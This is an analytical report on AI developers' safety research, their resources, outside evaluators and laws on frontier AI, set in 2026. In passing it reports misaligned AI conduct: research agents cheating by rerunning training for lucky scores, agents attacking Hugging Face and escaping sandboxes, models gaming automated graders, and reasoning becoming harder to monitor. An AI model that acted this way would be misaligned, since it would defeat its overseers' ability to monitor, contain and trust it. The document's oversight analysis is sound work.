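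Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted one, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. However, the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

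In their most relevant result for the plan of using each model to align its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising its score on this kind of audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

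The methods that produced these improvements also reduced the models' ability to follow precise instructions in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They still passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A company might not want to release a model with that much damage, so the agents had not quite completed the task.

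Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from those 39. In most of these cases, the agent repeated a training run to try to get a lucky score. The monitoring seems to have worked, although the researchers note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

The paper version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). "Well-characterized" here means that people had already discovered the failures and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only during days of agentic work, which would make each experiment slow, so they worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their results are therefore good evidence that AI can already do some safety research, but weak evidence that it can do the part that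 worries Bowkis and colleagues.

### How much of each company works on safety

No large developer appears to publish the share of its staff, spending or computing power that goes to safety. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size.

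| Developer | Safety staff | Money or computing power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lists teams, no headcount | No current share; most Astra training experiments from 20 July to 6 August 2026 tested safety and security changes |
| Anthropic | Lists teams, no headcount | No share; moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in spring 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | No headcount | No share |
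| Meta | Lists teams, no headcount | No share |
| Z.ai | 10 or more | No share |
| xAI | Index reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team | No share |

OpenAI's figure for Astra comes closest to a measurement, and it is based on the chips used rather than the number of runs. It covers only reinforcement learning on one class of models for less than three weeks, just after agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. Most of that work was meant to test whether new protections functioned. This repair work was clearly worth doing, but the figure doesn't show how much computing power OpenAI uses in an ordinary month on the problem Superalignment was supposed to solve.

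The largest sum comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, which has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. It promised to invest at least $1 billion of this in the year from March 2026, with resilience as a core focus. The money could pay for a lot of useful work outside the company, but it is not a safety budget for the laboratory building the automated researcher, and OpenAI has not said how much of it will go to alignment.

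The developers have a fair objection to any single percentage, because some work improves both a product and its safety. An engineer who makes a training environment harder to cheat in does both. Pachocki says that progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress in AI, and cites training on human feedback, which was important in making early assistants both useful and better behaved. A company could choose a generous definition and report that half its staff worked on safety. That is a reason to publish the definition along with the figure, as OpenAI did when it reported how much its researchers use agents. If OpenAI can classify agents' output by type of research, it can presumably estimate how much of that output concerns alignment.

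### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which still describes itself on its website as best known for developing the Asilomar principles, has repeatedly assessed AI developers. Its latest index, from July 2026, grades nine of them on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, assigned the grades.

All nine companies received their lowest or joint-lowest grade on "existential safety", which covers strategy for controlling very capable systems, internal monitoring, technical safety research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers credited the top three with a better research record than the others but found that even those three had "no explicit safety strategy". One reviewer called Anthropic's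 plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Asked in the survey whether they had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable, safe and beneficial, OpenAI and Meta said they had published one, while Anthropic and Z.ai said they had an internal one. Z.ai said it had not published its plan because the field was developing quickly and much remained uncertain, which raises the question of how detailed the plan is.

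The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments replaced it.

The institute is not neutral, because it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its index considers whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on the subject and whether it took part in the index's own survey. Both indicators count towards the grade for sharing information, so they do not explain the poor grades for existential safety. Those grades are averages of seven reviewers' judgements, and a company that thinks slow, empirical progress is the only realistic strategy will not satisfy a reviewer who wants a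 complete solution first.

Timing is a bigger limitation, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the July break-ins, the pauses, OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases and the August experiment. The next edition might well give OpenAI more credit for planning but less for how its earlier plans worked out.

### What developers say they are missing

In September 2026 OpenAI said it did not yet have a safe route to "aligned, full RSI". It added that it could not assume progress on safety would keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Its Superalignment team had written much the same three years earlier. The models had changed greatly since then and OpenAI had reached its goal of an AI research intern, but it still lacked the method that the team was meant to find by 2027.

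According to Pachocki, the basic difficulty is generalisation, or whether a model applies the values it learned in training to new situations. One common approach rewards good behaviour during training, which works well on average but depends on training covering enough situations. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of several other rules. Another approach starts the model off with well-behaved patterns of thought, but under enough pressure to achieve hard goals, the model can learn to turn those thoughts into excuses for bad behaviour.

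No satisfactory theory predicts which of these will hold up, and Pachocki doubts that people can develop one soon "without the help of more powerful AI". OpenAI therefore relies on watching how models behave, mainly by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down.

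Tests before deployment have gaps too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing tests missed the failures of the long-running model that kept leaving its sandbox. These failures were discovered only once some staff were using the model.

The plan is therefore circular, because people need more powerful AI to help them understand alignment but cannot rely on that AI until they understand alignment. Carlsmith's proposal to begin with work that people can check offers a way to start, and Anthropic's experiments show that this first step is feasible. Nobody has yet shown how to get from there to research that people cannot easily check.

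Principle 20 asks for careful planning and does not require anyone to have solved the problem in advance, so it would be unfair to treat OpenAI's admission simply as negligence. A company that publicly admits what it lacks and makes further progress depend on finding it is planning more carefully than one that claims to have everything under control. Pachocki writes that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", and wants widely mandated safety bars that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI also showed with its pauses that it would sometimes stop work to its own disadvantage. If alignment depends on studying more capable models, as it did with training on human feedback, refusing to build them might leave the problem unsolved for longer.

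That defence is persuasive about the admission but less so about the schedule. OpenAI has set a date for its automated researcher but not for finding a method to align it. Greater capability has helped with safety, but it is also one reason written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on. The promise to keep people involved will also come under pressure. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that companies will take people out of the loop once those people no longer contribute, because competitors will do the same.

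### Could anyone hold developers to these plans?

The Superalignment pledge does better on the first of the four tests than any plan that has replaced it. OpenAI announced a figure and a deadline in advance, so outsiders could tell that it had fallen short. The current plans describe a direction of research and conditions for continuing, but reserve no specific amount of effort for safety.

The pledge failed the second test because OpenAI's leaders could refuse the team's requests with no consequence except bad publicity. Today's promises to slow down if safety falls behind still let company leaders decide whether it has.

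Outsiders can check the research itself. Wen and colleagues released their code and data and described their own agents' cheating in detail. But the companies do not publish figures for the resources, so nobody outside can check those. Fortune had to rely on anonymous sources to find out what had happened to the 20%.

Automated safety research could do very well on the fourth test, because better agents would produce more safety research as well as more capability research, but only if safety keeps at least a constant share of the agents and chips. A fixed amount of computing power, like the one OpenAI promised in 2023, becomes less adequate every year. A developer that wants its safety effort to grow with automation would have to commit a percentage of its current agents and chips, updated as the total grows.

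## Outside evaluators and legal duties

An outsider working inside OpenAI in 2023 could have noticed fairly quickly that the Superalignment team was not getting its chips. The public learned this only in 2024. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors whose access to staff, data or models resembles an employee's. By then, California and the European Union had begun to require some reports by law. Embedded evaluators can see a lot but have no power to stop anything, while governments have that power but the law so far requires little reporting to them about automated research.

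### Why evaluators want to work inside

Outside testers used to receive a model after training, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, gives three reasons why this is too late. A company may already have used the model internally for months, during which a misaligned model could have tampered with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research also argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development.

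In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Anthropic also did that month, promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they could do so without giving them employee-like access.

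### Anthropic's terms with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work under the new arrangement. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they have company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

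Anthropic chose this arrangement because it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are to see this information on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

The loss of the veto is a real change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But readers had to rely on Anthropic's restraint, and the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report.

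Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

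The criticism about independence is fair as a matter of rules, but METR has acted more independently than its ties might suggest. It publicly found Anthropic's February evidence inadequate, and in November it wrote that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold months earlier. The other two criticisms are harder to answer. Six people cannot follow some 30,000 agents, so they have to sample the agents' work and rely on Anthropic's records. A bank supervisor works for a government that can fine or close the bank, whereas METR can only publish a critical report, which may embarrass Anthropic but doesn't oblige it to change anything.

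Access alone does not guarantee a good assessment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Because only six METR employees had access, other people can't easily repeat their tests.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is an example of outside evaluation on a commercially sensitive subject. Anthropic showed METR its own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model, and Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of this access as unprecedented. Lorica notes that METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

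Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. It removed most of the key evidence on the grounds that other developers could use it to go faster, which is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy. An account of which parts of training gain most from AI would be close to a set of instructions for competitors, so publishing it to warn people about an acceleration could make the acceleration worse.

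This reason can justify hiding almost anything relevant, because good evidence that AI is speeding up research usually includes some evidence of how it does so. The same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to make them. In doubtful cases, an outsider cannot tell which reason led to the redaction.

METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it had trouble describing some of the redactions without revealing what they covered. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore lose more by taking METR's word for it than they would if the evidence were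 clear, because another expert might reach a different estimate from the same data and nobody outside can check.

Mowshowitz reports that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore largely have to trust METR's conclusion that there was no obvious obstacle to further acceleration.

Companies were more open in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The exercise examined whether agents inside the companies might act against them, which reveals less about how to train a better model. Disclosure may therefore be hardest to get on recursive self-improvement, the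 subject of principle 22.

The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic to obtain the full assessment and whatever else the company knows, and Mowshowitz agrees. A subpoena is a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony. A committee could read the evidence in private, which would largely address Anthropic's worry about competitors, as long as nothing leaked. But a subpoena would be a poor substitute for regular reporting, because Congress would learn only what was happening at one company in October 2026, and the figures would probably be out of date by the time its staff understood the documents. A subpoena to Anthropic alone would also penalise the only developer that had let anyone make such an assessment.

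### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme as a pilot in which each organisation has its own questions and works under agreed rules. The table compares OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's.

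| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Its risk assessments, with no company veto | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, stages of training, data and monitoring records | Two reports | Scope, redactions and confirmation of what employees say |
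| METR at OpenAI | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Its findings | Scope, redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | One report, on released models only | Approval of staff, further access and redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings as the work proceeds | Scope and redactions |

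The most detailed account is *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. It describes six weeks of unpaid work, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It writes that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

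Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models, which are the ones most likely to be doing research inside the company. If Transluce found that one of them was deceiving its users, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings, but it would have to leave the result out of its public report.

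Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. They will look for incentives to do so in training, try to provoke such behaviour in tests, search for attempts during internal use, and check whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind them. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models could increasingly favour whatever the automated grader seemed to reward over what users had asked for as reinforcement learning went on.

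OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact evidence because it is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how redactions limit its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency". Readers still won't see the redacted evidence, but they will learn if a company has refused a reasonable request.

METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

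OpenAI allowed all this voluntarily, and it is useful. But none of the four agreements covers how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. METR has assessed this at Anthropic, but no outsider has done so at OpenAI. Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, and a study of the speedup would be a good addition to it.

### The dismissed researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

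The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was Korbak's job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who was right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company that shows evaluators its most valuable secrets needs rules about who may tell them what, and an employee could break such a rule with good intentions. Whoever was right, a researcher who isn't sure what the rules allow, and has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over them, will probably tell an evaluator less.

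OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research may add to this reluctance. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule protects OpenAI against one person's mistake or grudge, but an employee who wants the public to know something must expect the company to examine the statement first. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the pilot's conditions unacceptable.

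### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and twelve co-authors describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions, while giving government bodies the means to verify what the companies claim. (One of them has since moved to Anthropic and another to the state office that receives the companies' reports, so the people who understand these laws do not stay on one side for long.)

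SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

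SB 53 is unusually relevant to automated research because its duties cover internal use. They would apply to Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, for example, even if it were never offered to customers. But the act does not name AI research automation or require a company to report that its research has doubled in speed. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Faster research makes such incidents more likely but is not itself such an incident. Ziosi and co-authors list recursive self-improvement among the challenges California still needs to respond to.

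The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation and injured nobody, so it is debatable whether the attack met the definition.

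The duty to comply with a published framework makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the company writes the promise and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company can also decide which document the law covers. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to call its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The threshold for accelerated research that Anthropic crossed in November may therefore not bind it under California law.

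Unclear wording in a framework also helps the company that wrote it. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, partly by arguing that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who work on safety if they report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem. The list does not include outside evaluators. Whatever happened in Korbak's case, a safety researcher who tells METR more than their employer allows cannot count on this part of the law for protection. Adding accredited evaluators to the list would be a fairly simple amendment.

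### Europe, New York and Washington

The European Union comes closest to naming recursive self-improvement as a risk. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when identifying risks, and treats AI that creates or improves other AI on its own as a possible route to losing control. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also estimate when they will have models that pass their next level of risk.

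OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, 3% is $1.5 billion, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million.

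The EU's AI Act is weak on models that developers use only internally. It generally applies to models that a company places on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. If a developer never intended to sell a model and used it only to design others, the AI Office might have no right to a report on it. The developer would have to account for that research when it sold a resulting model, but by then the research would be finished.

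New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The governor and legislature agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. It requires developers to publish a safety framework but imposes no separate duty on research automation. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted a similar approach.

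In June 2026 a federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, calls the result licensing in practice.

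The Commerce Department's action was stronger than anything a state has done, because it made a company's leading products unavailable for nearly three weeks. But a developer could not have read the rule beforehand, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Access is also tied to a model's release, so the arrangement is not designed for models kept for internal use.

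| Law | Does it name AI research automation? | What developers report | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Safety framework, summaries of internal risks, incidents | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, in the code, as a capability to consider | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | The AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
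| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | Safety framework, incidents within 72 hours | The public and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Access depends on release, not on research use | Early access to models | Federal government | None under the voluntary framework, but export controls in practice |

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that September with stricter rules than the states had passed. It would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before deployment and fine violators at least $1 million a day.

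China may add its own rules. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could apply to research as well as release, unlike most American rules. But the announcement is not a law and does not yet require Chinese developers to report anything.

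### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, without waiting for a law on automated research. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit concerns a failure of containment, but it could affect how companies run research agents. If a court holds a developer responsible for what its agents foreseeably do, the company will have a financial reason to supervise every agent with access to real systems.

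The case could also reveal documents that OpenAI would not have published, including what it knew beforehand about models escaping their test environments. But a lawsuit starts after someone has been harmed and usually takes years. It suits an incident with an identifiable victim much better than a gradual handover of research to AI, which may have no victim until late in the process.

### Proposals for compulsory reporting

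OpenAI wants the law to require companies like itself to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This would fill the most obvious gap in SB 53, and OpenAI deserves credit for requesting a duty that would apply to itself. Its value would depend on what companies had to measure. OpenAI counts agent-workdays and Anthropic estimates the share of research that Claude leads, so nobody can compare the two companies. If companies could choose their own measures, each would probably choose one that made it look responsible.

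The three measures Anthropic proposed in September could be the basis for a common standard. They cover AI's share of research, computing power and oversight of agents, and the company wants embedded evaluators from several organisations to monitor all three. The oversight measure is probably the hardest to define, but it is the most important for control, because a company could safely automate more of its research if it could show that people still caught and corrected the agents' mistakes.

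*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) details how companies would measure their use of computing power. Each company would keep a database of all its computing work, recording the chip hours each job used, who ran it, which model and data it involved and what it was for. The company would then classify the work as capability research or something else and publish the totals. In one example, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing power when nobody is slowing down. Under an agreement to slow down, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

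When OpenAI moved chips away from Astra in August, other models took up most of them. A restriction on a single model misses this kind of shift, but a published total for capability research would have shown that the total hardly changed. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, since a company under competitive pressure could relabel its work. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That is probably good enough to detect a cut from 66% to 20%, but not a small violation.

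The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a less demanding plan. It wants to work out better practices with companies, which might later inform formal technical standards, and is explicitly not trying to impose requirements. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several of the methods used to manage risk, and that dangers now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their models.

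AISI's November primer on AI research automation discusses actions developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public keep track. It gives two reasons for concern. The first is that faster research could bring forward dangerous cyber and biological capabilities before anyone has developed and tested protections against them. The second is that as AI does more of the research, each generation of models has more influence on the next.

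Governments would need different evidence for each of these concerns. For the first, they would need to know how fast companies' models, including unreleased ones, were becoming more capable, and how long companies took to test new safeguards. For the second, they would need to know which decisions about a new model its predecessor had made, and who had checked them. They could not learn much about either concern from a single figure for the share of research done by AI.

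Voluntary cooperation has some advantages. Companies may show AISI things they would hide from a regulator, and a government that writes detailed rules now could lock a bad measure into law. Anthropic's repeated changes to its own threshold show how easily that could happen. But a government can require regular reports without yet deciding how much automation is too much. SB 53 already requires such reports on internal risks, and adding research automation to them would take a company very little extra work if it already collects the figures.

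### Power to act on what outsiders find

The statutes do well on the first of the four tests because they set out duties and penalties before any particular case arises. The federal arrangement does badly, since Anthropic could hardly have prepared for an unpublished rule. The evaluators' contracts also fix many terms in advance, but OpenAI can still decide during an assessment how much more an evaluator may see.

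Few of these measures would bind a developer that wanted to continue. The evaluators cannot order a developer to stop. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework but generally lets it write a weaker one, and the fine is trivial for a leading developer. The European penalties are large enough to matter, but they may not apply to a model used only for research. The Commerce Department has shown that it can remove a model from sale, but it hasn't used that power to limit research inside a company.

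Developers have made the most progress since 2017 in allowing outside checks. A nonprofit has spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and publicly disagreed with the company, which would have been hard to imagine at Asilomar. But Anthropic can still decide how much of the evidence other people see, and OpenAI has not allowed a comparable study.

All of them fall short on the fourth test. A developer sends California the same summary on the same schedule whether AI leads 10% or 90% of its research, and neither company has promised more evaluators as it uses more agents. A reporting law could fix this by requiring more frequent reports and wider access for evaluators at stated levels of automation. Lawmakers would first need an agreed way to measure those levels, and the companies that would have to report them currently have most of the data.
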